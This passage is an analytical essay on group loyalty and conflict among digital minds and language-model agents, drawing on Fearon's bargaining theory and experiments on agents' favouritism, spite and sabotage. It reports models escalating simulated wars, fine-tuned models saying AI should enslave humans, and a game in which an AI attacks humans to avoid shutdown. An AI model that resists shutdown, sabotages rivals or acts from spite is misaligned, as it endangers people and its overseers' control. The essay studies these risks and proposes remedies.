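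This difference was small and barely statistically significant, but the later studies pointed in the same direction. In one of them, reminders of robot workers led to more equal wages for in-group and out-group members in an economic simulation. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole.

Competition for jobs may have the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* links automation to tension between native-born workers and immigrants, whom many see as rivals for the remaining jobs. Robots may both remind people of what they have in common and make them compete harder with each other.

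People who believe that AI can gain only if humans lose are more averse to it. In ten studies reported in *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), this belief made AI seem more of a threat to human identity, which led people to deny its competence and refuse to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people or did tasks that people also do, and weaker when the task was dangerous. People may therefore see a machine that does their kind of work as a rival, although they can come to see it as an ally when it is on their team.

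If robots can make human groups feel closer to each other, humans might do the same for groups of digital minds. Copies of rival models could come to see each other as fellow digital minds when they deal with people, particularly people who treat all software alike. This is speculation by analogy, and the results for gpt-4o-mini don't support it.

### Where different digital minds might stand

An emulation would remember a human childhood and perhaps a human family, so it might still think of itself as human. It would also start with the original person's opinions of machines, so an emulation of someone who distrusted AI could distrust language-model agents and side with humans against them. The main division would then separate humans and emulations from other digital minds.

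That loyalty might not last if people refused to accept emulations as human. An emulation would be as sensitive to rejection as the person it came from, and if its old friends treated it as a mere program, it would have reasons to look for company among other digital minds.

PsyPost reports on experiments into whether people who see emotional abilities in AI become more willing to mistreat human employees. If that effect is real and extends to emulations, accepting digital minds as similar to humans could lower people's regard for humans without improving the treatment of digital minds. But people's reactions to chatbots and robots are weak evidence of how they would react to a digital copy of a relative.

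A brain-inspired mind would have no human past to identify with. If Byrnes is right that experience determines who counts as a friend, the mind's loyalties would depend on who raised it and how they treated it. A mind raised by kind human trainers might prefer people to other digital minds, and one raised among copies might prefer the copies, just as the white rats helped the strain they grew up with.

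Language-model agents learn from text in which "we" usually means some group of people, and developers then train them to serve human users. Both facts could help explain why gpt-4o-mini treated humans fairly. But developers can change what a model identifies with. In Hao and Ho's experiment, short dialogues about identity made models favour their own lineage as a successor. Similar training might make a model identify with AI in general, or with humanity.

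### An experiment with four recipients

The example of the two firms could be tested on language models now. An agent without an assigned character would receive points that it could keep or give to a human colleague, a digital colleague, a human rival or a digital rival. Researchers could then see whether it favors colleagues over rivals more strongly than it favors digital minds over humans. They could have a program rewrite all messages in the same neutral prose so that writing style doesn't affect the result.

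The researchers could test for hostility by adding the two pools from the peaceful-option game, one that helps the agent's own side without harming anyone and one that helps it at the rivals' expense. They should then repeat the test after the agent has watched humans and digital minds each favour their own kind. An agent that is fair to humans at first may not stay fair after a quarrel, since most of Chen's models treated outsiders very differently after a partisan history.

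## How favouritism turns into conflict, or does not

Most groups that favour their own members are not fighting anyone, largely because fighting destroys things that both sides want. Digital minds loyal to different groups would have the same reason to avoid it. Whether they fought would depend less on how strongly they favoured their own side than on whether the sides could reach a deal and trust each other to keep it. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states, and much of their reasoning applies to any agents that weigh gains against losses.

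### The deals that both sides prefer to war

The political scientist Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that explaining a war requires showing what stopped the two sides from reaching a settlement, as well as what a side hoped to gain by fighting. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce and keep what the war would have destroyed.

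Suppose sides A and B dispute computing time worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers peace if it gets more than 0.5, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting.

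A change in strength moves the range but doesn't narrow it. If B became stronger and A's chance of winning fell to 0.5, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.6. B would get a better deal, but both sides would still have the same reason to make one.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Computing time and money would be easy to divide, but a master password, or the decision about which version of a mind to copy, would be harder. The sides could still take turns, draw lots or pay compensation. Fearon notes that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

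He also assumes that neither side likes gambling. A side that dislikes risk will accept less to avoid war, which widens the range of deals acceptable to both sides. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this idea to conflict between AIs and humans. It suggests making AIs averse to risking resources, so that they would choose a fairly reliable payment for cooperating over a rebellion that might fail.

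### What hostility does to the range

Both sides in this model care only about their own share, which corresponds to γ = 0 in the formula with weights α and γ. Peace doesn't require them to like each other, and a side with some goodwill towards the other would be even easier to satisfy.

Hostility is different. Fearon sets aside the case of states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and his model has no term for wanting the other side to lose. Adding one takes only a little algebra, although the result is an illustration and not part of his theory. Let each side value the other's loss at s times an equal gain of its own, so that s is γ with the sign reversed. If A's share is x, peace is worth x − s(1 − x) to A. War is worth (p − c_A) − s(1 − p − c_B), where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. A prefers peace if

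x > p − (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s)

and the same steps show that B prefers peace if

x < p + (c_B − s·c_A)/(1 + s)

The distance between these two limits is the width of the bargaining range:

(c_A + c_B)(1 − s)/(1 + s)

| Attitude of both sides | s | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some goodwill (γ = 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 |
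| Mild hostility (γ = −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.546 to 0.654 | 0.108 |
| Strong hostility | 0.5 | 0.567 to 0.633 | 0.067 |
| Other's loss counts as much as own gain | 1 | None | 0 |

At s = 1, each side cares only about the gap between them. War damages each side by 0.1 and leaves the expected gap unchanged, so avoiding the damage no longer gives them a reason to make a deal.

Hostility can close the range completely only if both sides are hostile. If only A is hostile, the width is (c_A + c_B)/(1 + s), which is still 0.1 when s is 1. In general, the range closes when the product of the two sides' values of s reaches 1. People rarely come close to this in experiments such as those by Böhm and colleagues. If digital minds inherited ordinary human attitudes, hostility alone would seldom make a deal impossible. The main danger is that hostility narrows the range, so that smaller problems of other kinds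 can close it.

### Deals that fail without hatred

One of those problems is disagreement about who would win. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance and B thinks the same about itself, each expects 0.5 from war after the cost of fighting, and no deal can offer both more. Without hostility, the two sides' estimates of A's chance have to differ by 0.2 to eliminate the range of deals that both prefer to war. With hostility at s = 0.5, a difference of 0.067 is enough.

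The sides could compare what they know, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Each also has a reason to hide how it plans to win, since revealing the plan might make it lose. Each side will therefore doubt what the other tells it.

Favouritism could do damage by biasing whom agents believe. Two groups of agents like those in Lei and colleagues' persona experiments might each accept their own side's forecast of a war and dismiss the other side's warnings. This bias may be more dangerous than a bias about whom to help, though nobody seems to have tested it in negotiations.

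An advantage in striking first can also close the range. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A then needs at least 0.6 to keep the peace and B will concede at most 0.6, so the range has closed. At s = 0.5, a difference of about seven percentage points between attacking and waiting would have the same effect. Cyberattacks, which can be over before the victim reacts, might well give a larger advantage. Still, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

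Backups could also narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, because a lineage that can restore its dead members loses less by fighting. Shulman makes a similar argument about a superorganism that might risk a first strike. If backups cut each side's loss from 0.1 to 0.02, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. Destroyed hardware would still be expensive to replace, so the losses from a war between digital minds might depend mostly on how many machines were destroyed.

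Even a narrow bargaining range leaves room for peace. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. These calculations can therefore help identify dangerous situations, but they can't predict which ones will end in a fight.

Language models have missed deals that would have left everyone better off, even without arbitrary group labels dividing them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test in which 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another experiment, models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even when they started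 from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but they show that agents can end up in conflict without first favouring their own group.

### Why fast copying could provoke an attack

Copying can lead to war between two sides that feel no hostility and agree completely about their strength. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 in each of four rounds, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining prizes. If A attacks immediately, it can expect to gain 4 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.3.

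Suppose that B is copying itself so fast that A's chance of winning will be only 0.2 from the second round onwards. B can offer A all of the first prize. But in the second round, B could expect 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3 from a war, so it won't let A have more than 0.7 of the three remaining prizes. Peace therefore gives A at most 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and A does better by attacking in the first round, before its chance of winning falls.

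Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 0.6 in every round, because A would end up with 2.4 instead of 2.3 and B with 1.6 instead of 1.5. B could sincerely promise this today, but nothing would stop it from demanding more once it is stronger, and A knows that. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. His own version has no final round but works in much the same way. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

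The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.5 in the second round, 0.35 in the third and 0.2 in the fourth. A could expect 3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 from a war in the second round, so B would have to leave it at least that much to keep the peace. With the first prize added, A would get at least 2.4, more than the 2.3 it could expect from attacking at once. B can also satisfy A in the later rounds, so the same final loss of power need not cause a war if it happens gradually.

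A human population takes decades to double, but a digital mind with spare machines could double its numbers in minutes, so its access to hardware would determine how fast it grew. Building a data centre is slow and hard to hide, but seizing or renting one could be quick. Rival lineages might therefore watch each other's access to hardware more closely than each other's intentions. A rival's goodwill would reassure a lineage only if the lineage believed that the rival's future copies would share it. Fearon notes that a rising side can have a reason to limit its own growth or hand over some of its new strength, because this may save it from being attacked.

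### Attack and defence between groups

Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker, but a human group has to persuade its members to fight, and each would rather let someone else take the risk. Experimenters study this with contests in which one group attacks and another defends. In a typical version, three attackers and three defenders start with 20 units each and decide how many to contribute. If the attackers contribute more in total than the defenders, they take everything the defenders have left. Otherwise, all six players keep what they did not contribute.

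If the attackers contribute 15 units and the defenders 24, the attack fails and the players keep 81 of their original 120 units. If the defenders contribute only 12, they lose their remaining 48. According to De Dreu and Triki, defence is strong enough to prevent defeat in most conflicts between groups of social vertebrates, both in theory and in observation. Most attacks therefore leave both sides worse off.

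An attacker in this game may want the defenders' money without wishing to hurt them. People also sometimes attack first out of fear, to remove a threat. A weakly parochial or even indifferent group could therefore start a fight, and its victims might reasonably mistake its greed or fear for hatred.

De Dreu and Triki describe several ways groups get their members to take part in conflict. Among the Turkana of East Africa, raid organisers promise reluctant men an attractive share of what they capture. Groups also reward bravery with status and punish people who stay behind. Leaders sometimes give speeches to create hatred of the enemy, which lowers γ in the formula, and bonding rituals make members care more about each other, which raises α. Some hostility may therefore result from preparing for war, even if it later makes peace harder.

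A lineage of self-sacrificing copies would have little need for speeches or bribes to get its members to fight, so its leaders, if any, would have less reason to stir up hatred. But they would also be free of a restraint on human leaders, whose people may refuse to fight. This is an inference from Shulman's theory, and no experiment has tested it on copies of a brain-inspired mind.

### What software populations would select for

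A population of digital minds could begin with little hostility and acquire more through selection. In Choi and Bowles's model, parochial altruists spread because the children of winning groups replaced the losers. The same process would need several conditions to hold in software:

| Condition | Foragers in the model | Software populations |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 26 people per generation; parochial altruists do worse in larger groups | Often much larger, but size hardly matters if all members are copies |
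| Migration | 25% of each generation moves | Owners can choose anything from isolation to complete mixing |
| Differences between groups | Arise largely by chance | Probably small between groups on one model and larger between models |
| Replacement | Winners' children replace the losers' dead | Copies of a successful product replace an unsuccessful one, usually without violence |
| Inheritance | Children inherit a mixture of their parents' traits | Exact copies inherit everything; newly trained versions may not |

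Group size matters in the model because small groups differ more by chance. If half of a population are fighters and groups form at random, the share of fighters typically differs from the average by about ten percentage points in a group of 26 and about one point in a group of 2,600. But if each group consists of copies of one mind, every group has either all fighters or none, whatever its size.

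Copying therefore removes an obstacle to selection between groups and makes the outcome more extreme. In Choi and Bowles's model, a group made up entirely of parochial altruists would always destroy a group with none if the two met. The model's rule that equally strong groups never fight comes from primate behaviour, so software might not follow it.

Groups of language models can also differ because their members influence one another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. Agents met in pairs and each chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers recorded how four models would respond to every possible memory, then used these responses to simulate populations too large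 to run directly.

Larger populations were more predictable. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, compared with 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single agents based on Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

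Different models sometimes settled on opposite words. Given "her" and "his", large groups running on Qwen or Phi chose "her", while those on GPT-4o or Llama chose "his", although the models had almost the same preferences when tested alone. If conduct towards outsiders spreads in the same way, large groups running on one model would end up much alike, and selection would have few differences between them to act on. Groups running on different models could still differ sharply. However, Flint and colleagues studied word choice, not hostility, every population ran on a single model, and any agent could meet any other. The study's clearest practical lesson is that a test on ten agents may not show how 1,000 will behave.

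Migration also works against parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's model. In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), migration between generations determines whether agents evolve to be selfish or to care about others. A company that kept all copies of its agents on its own machines, perhaps just to protect trade secrets, would cut migration to almost nothing, while one that regularly exchanged agents with other companies would increase it.

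### Replacement without violence

Software can replace other software without fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that developers and users adopt some AI systems and discard others according to how well they perform. If a company loses its customers and shuts down its agents, a competitor might rent the same machines and run copies of its own agents on them, which in evolutionary terms has the same result as conquest.

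But the market would select for different traits from those that win wars. Agents that help their fellow copies may finish more work, so competition could favour a high α. Harming outsiders usually diverts effort from that work, and customers have no reason to reward the harm. Economic models of partner choice also show how favouritism might spread peacefully. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) considers "parochial efficient" agents, which achieve the greatest joint payoff when matched with their own type.

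Sabotage becomes worthwhile when survival depends on relative performance. Suppose two teams each produce 100 units of work, and one of them can either raise its own output by 5 or cut its rival's by 10. The team has reason to improve if the owner rewards total output, but to sabotage if the owner keeps only whichever team is ahead, because a lead of 10 is better than a lead of 5. Sabotage is less useful when there are many competitors, since hurting one of them helps all the others as much as it helps the saboteur.

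Some evidence suggests that the effects of selection differ between models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a cooperation game over several generations, where later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. Since all the populations played the same game, the models' starting dispositions must have mattered. The models date from 2024. The game also had no opposing groups, so the experiment does not show that selection would produce parochial altruists.

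### How training could produce spite

Selection also happens during training, before an agent meets any customers or enemies. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. The spite may apply to everyone, to those who have wronged the agent or to members of a particular group. The last kind is out-group hostility. They give four ways in which training might produce spite:

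- **It pays to seem vindictive.** Other agents may give in to an agent that doesn't mind a costly fight. In the bargaining example, A would normally accept anything above 0.5, but if it alone is hostile, with s = 1, it will fight for anything less than 0.6.
- **Harming others raises the score.** If training keeps whichever agent does best, damaging a competitor is as good as improving.
- **The agent copies people.** Human examples include a good deal of pointless retaliation.
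- **A useful habit spreads too far.** An agent that learns to punish cheats might start to value punishment even where it deters nobody.

Relative scoring closely matches the bargaining model. An agent rewarded for its lead over a single rival is learning to act as though s = 1, where no deal is better than war for both sides. If it is rewarded for its lead over the average of ten rivals, s is only 0.1 towards each of them, and the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is still about 0.16 wide. The most dangerous arrangement would be a contest between two teams, because every outsider's loss counts in full. Macé and colleagues likewise suspect that hostility to outsiders could arise when training divides agents into groups and selects on how well each group does compared with the others.

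Researchers already train language models on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses such games to improve reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) aims to extend the method with artificially generated games. An agent that learns to win at a board game need not become spiteful outside it, just as most chess players don't. In a review of its work in 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Macé and colleagues' article, said that it had investigated whether such training makes models spiteful in other settings but had not yet published the results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict as a largely unanswered question.

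Related experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AI should enslave humans, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. This makes the fourth route more plausible. But the training examples were harmful to users, unlike an ordinary move in a game, and the experiments did not measure hostility between groups.

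Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. They acknowledge that rivals might offer worse terms to an agent they believed to be without spite. In the bargaining example, A could lose the benefit of refusing anything below 0.6. They expect the effect to be fairly small, partly because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful an agent is.

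The same uncertainty makes spite hard to test for, because an agent that punishes a cheat may be vindictive or may be protecting itself from being cheated again. A researcher could try to tell which by letting it harm the cheat only by giving up something of its own, in a final round that nobody else would learn about. An agent that punished only to deter would have no reason to do so. An emulation might well do it anyway, because people often take revenge that deters nobody. A brain-inspired mind might not, if its designers followed Byrnes and left out the rewards for provoking enemies and enjoying their pain. But training it in contests between teams could still teach it to treat a rival's loss as a success.

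## What reduces hostility between groups

Scoring agents on their own results rather than their lead over rivals would prevent one source of spite. Other remedies have to work on minds that already belong to groups. They can change how members feel about outsiders, what members think their group approves of, what members want, or what they stand to lose by fighting. Changing one of these may do little to change the others. For example, two lineages on friendly terms could still fight over hardware if neither trusted the other's future copies.

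### Contact and shared goals

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they have equal status, a common goal and the support of the authorities. The results of Muzafer Sherif's holiday camps fit this idea. After contests had turned two groups of boys against each other, shared meals didn't help, and the boys threw food at each other. They began to get on when Sherif set problems that needed both groups, such as repairing the camp's water supply. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only a few camps and Sherif was testing his own theory.

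In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green found 27 experiments that randomly assigned people to contact with another group and measured the results after a delay. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the experiments tested interracial contact among adults over 25.

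Field trials that recorded what people did are more useful here, because less prejudice does not always mean better behaviour. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christians displaced by Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and to be training with Muslims six months later. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Outside football, however, they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

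A later trial shows how much the common goal matters. For *Types of Contact* (2021), Matt Lowe ran cricket leagues for young men of different castes in India. Playing alongside men from other castes led to more friendships across castes and less favouritism towards one's own caste, whereas playing against them generally reduced contact between castes.

Keeping groups apart may also increase discrimination between them. In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren put young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria into mixed or single-religion computer classes. After 16 weeks, prejudice was the same in both kinds of class. In games with money, men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes. This was mainly because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination compared with taking no course.

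The nearest equivalent for digital minds would be teams whose members come from different lineages, have different owners, and succeed or fail together. A firm whose agents work only with copies of themselves would resemble the single-religion classes. An emulation would probably respond to a mixed team much as the original person would. A brain-inspired mind might respond more strongly if contact began early, as it did for the rats raised with another strain. In either case, goodwill might not extend beyond the team.

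Some of the benefit may not require contact. The chance to help the other team made Weisel's students less willing to harm it. They had heard nothing about what that team had done, so gratitude can't explain the change. Designers could easily copy this by making sure that agents from different groups first meet where they can help each other. However, each student made only two decisions, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

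### Reprimands, apologies and returned points

Language-model agents learn much of their favouritism from what they have seen their group do, so the conduct a group visibly accepts should matter a great deal. To test this, Chen had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds after the usual ten, while the rest of the group went along with them. The agent rated how strongly it identified with each group on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting the out-group rating from the in-group rating gives a score between −6 and 6.

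The betrayal reduced this score from strongly positive to around zero or below. Agents on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models also gave far less to members who had taken no part in the betrayal, mostly keeping the points for themselves. Neutral rounds alone did not reverse these effects.

In round 16, the culprits apologised, the culprits returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The table gives the scores in round 30 for five of the models:

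| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| gpt-4o | −2.6 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-6-astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Apologies and returned points came next and were about equally effective. Whatever the remedy, victims running on the stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing.

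But repairing a group can also restore its bias against outsiders. On gpt-5.6-terra, agents favoured their own group over the other by 2.3 points out of ten if nobody had tried to repair the damage, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand, which was the most effective repair.

A group that wanted peace would have to reprimand members who mistreated outsiders, which Chen did not test. A related experiment suggests that this might work. When a member was caught cheating, most agents would give up a point to disavow the cheat. If the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share who did so fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and o3. Agents on these models evidently follow their group when deciding whom to condemn. However, agents on several models, including o3, were also more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards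 a cheat from the other group.

One generous act seems to have little effect on how agents treat the rest of a group. When a tournament winner shared the prize with its group, the other members hardly changed how they treated one another. Chen concludes that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour, whereas a single act affects one agent's reputation. A conciliatory gesture by one member of a rival group might therefore help only that member.

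A brain-inspired mind that wanted its companions' approval would have its own reason to heed their reprimands. But near-identical copies in a lineage have the same dispositions, so if one thinks that cheating outsiders is acceptable, the others probably do too, and none will object.

### Changing groups

Rival groups might have less to fight about if agents could move between them. Chen set up societies of three groups that differed greatly in wealth and offered each agent a free move to another group, with no change to its own wealth. Agents on eight of the 15 models refused every offer, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. They usually explained their refusals by saying that their fellow members had supported them.

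Invitations worked better on some models. When the richest other group invited them, all the gpt-4o-mini agents moved, as did 93% of the gpt-4o agents and about half of the gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.1 agents. At most 3% accepted on six other OpenAI models, and at most 2% on the Claude models.

Mistreatment by another group was a much stronger reason to leave, but when there were only two groups, victims almost never said they would go, because they would have had to join their persecutors. Chen then added a neutral third group and deducted three of an agent's ten points for leaving. All the persecuted agents on gpt-4.1, gpt-4o and gpt-6-astra still left, and between 82% and 100% of the agents that left joined the neutral group. Agents that seem loyal during a conflict may be staying partly because they have nowhere else to go.

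Changing groups redirected agents' favouritism but didn't end it. On 14 of the 15 models, agents that had moved favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one, by as much as 9.8 points on gpt-5.6-terra. On most models, members dividing points between a newcomer and an established member gave the newcomer only about one point in ten. Agents on five models still rewarded companions from their old group who had treated them well. These ties between groups may be the most useful result of letting agents move.

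In the same experiments, favouritism on gpt-4.1-mini was 4.0 points when Chen printed each agent's wealth beside its name, compared with 6.7 without the figures. Agents also showed less favouritism when the printed amounts were equal. Extra information may give an agent something besides the label to act on. Adding it is also easier than making agents anonymous, since hiding labels fails if agents can still recognise names.

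Software can easily change owners, so moving agents between firms might soften a conflict between owners. It might leave a conflict between lineages unchanged, because a mind can't leave its lineage.

### Training a model out of "us and them"

Developers can also try to train the bias away. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, developed a method called ingroup-outgroup neutralization. It has four steps:

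1. A model writes sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", sometimes in the role of an American conservative or liberal.
2. GPT-4.1 scores each sentence from 0 to 100 for solidarity with the in-group or hostility to the out-group, and the researchers keep the most biased ones.
3. GPT-4.1 writes a moral judgement of each remaining sentence, then a more balanced version of that judgement.
4. The model being treated trains on the balanced judgements. It then goes through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Here, the balanced judgements are the preferred answers.

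The researchers used 3,000 sentences to train three older open models. With no political role, the average scores changed as follows:

| Model | Solidarity before and after | Hostility before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7b | 64.1 and 22.6 | 75.4 and 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 and 21.4 | 65.7 and 24.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 64.5 and 20.0 | 56.7 and 27.3 |

Prama and colleagues describe this as a reduction in sentiment divergence of up to 69%. Showing the models a few examples in the prompt, without any training, usually reduced the scores by less than 20%.

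These are large changes, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the balanced judgements and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write text that GPT-4.1 scores as neutral. A low score for "We are" sentences is also a strange goal, because an agent can speak warmly of its own group and still treat outsiders just as well.

Prama and colleagues measured bias only in sentences, and nobody seems to have tested whether their training changes choices that require an agent to give something up. Chen's results suggest the training would not change such choices much. In the task that required a sacrifice, ten rounds of experience added 7.75 points to gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism, more than three times its label effect. Even if the training removed the whole label effect, a few rounds among partisan agents could restore most of the bias. To prevent this, developers would have to train models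 not to copy other agents' favouritism. This is at least achievable, since Claude Opus 5.5 largely did not copy it.

Training might also reduce hostility without reducing loyalty. According to Hu and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions wrote significantly fewer negative "they" sentences than their counterparts without that training, but the drop in positive "we" sentences was not significant.

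A more direct approach is to find the parts of a model that produce the bias and disable them. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, ranked the connections between components in four models by how much they contributed to the bias. They replaced the signals along the top 1% with signals from a prompt that named no real group. In Llama-3 8B, this reduced the bias score by 36%, while replacing the signals along the same number of random connections reduced it by 10%. But the targeted replacement also made the model considerably worse at ordinary language tasks, so those connections evidently do much more than produce bias.

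In Llama-3, only a third of the 300 connections that mattered most for positive "we" sentences were also among the top 300 for negative "they" sentences, so separating hostility from loyalty may be possible in that model. Neutralization training sharply reduces the bias in what a model writes, but in GPT-2 Small, 98% of the top connections stayed the same afterward. The training may have suppressed the bias without removing the connections that produce it.

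### Leaving drives out of a brain-inspired mind

Designers of a brain-inspired mind could decide what it finds rewarding before it learns anything. Leaving out the two hostile rewards, as Byrnes suggests, might keep γ from becoming negative, but the mind could still harm outsiders to benefit its group.

The earlier agent with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, for example, would pay 2 to give its group 6 even if outsiders lost 6. Designers could prevent this in two ways:

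- **Weaken loyalty.** If α falls to 0.4, the agent declines. It will still pay 2 to help its group harmlessly, but it will no longer pay 2.5 for the same benefit, as it would have done before.
- **Strengthen concern for outsiders.** If γ rises to 0.2, the agent also declines, but it helps its group exactly as much as before.

If designers can widen a digital mind's sympathy, that is better than weakening its attachments. They might build detectors that respond to other programs as well as to faces and voices, then raise the mind among varied companions. A mind built without social attachment could become what Byrnes calls a "ruthless sociopath", and one built without the desire for approval would have one less reason to protect a good reputation.

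Preventing a mind from seeing group differences could also reduce cooperation. In Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, cooperation collapsed when helping required a large sacrifice and agents could not see the colours that marked each other's groups.

Even the hostile drives may be useful, because revenge can deter cheating. Suppose a cheat gains $3 from each victim, and a victim can pay $1 to make the cheat lose $4. If every victim takes revenge, cheating loses money. But a mind that gets no satisfaction from revenge, and will never meet the cheat again, has no reason to pay. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) that people paid to punish those who contributed little to a common pool, and that cooperation broke down when they could not punish. A population without vengeful drives would need courts or shared records to deter cheats.

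All this applies to minds that designers build from scratch. An emulation arrives with its drives and memories already connected, and the experiment on Llama-3 suggests that altering such a system is risky. Brain regions such as the amygdala have more than one function, so weakening an emulation's response to enemies might weaken its response to friends too. Making such a change without the emulation's consent would be a serious wrong if emulations are conscious.

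### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law instead of the minds. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals from their owners. Today's law would treat such a system as property, so its owner could shut it down or retrain it at will. The system would have a reason to strike first, and humans who expected this would have the same reason. Their model uses these illustrative payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

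| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. "Attack" here includes shutting an AI down.

Salib and Goldstein argue that basic protections for AIs, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, are an unreliable solution because they benefit AIs only by taking the same amount from humans. Suppose humans control an AI but leave it a benefit t, keeping 5,000 − t for themselves. The AI submits only if t is above 1,000, its payoff from fighting back. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if t is below 2,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible.

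Trade can reduce hostility because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack, since a successful attacker could destroy them, but they can enforce an ordinary deal, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals bring each side 5,001, more than either could get by attacking.

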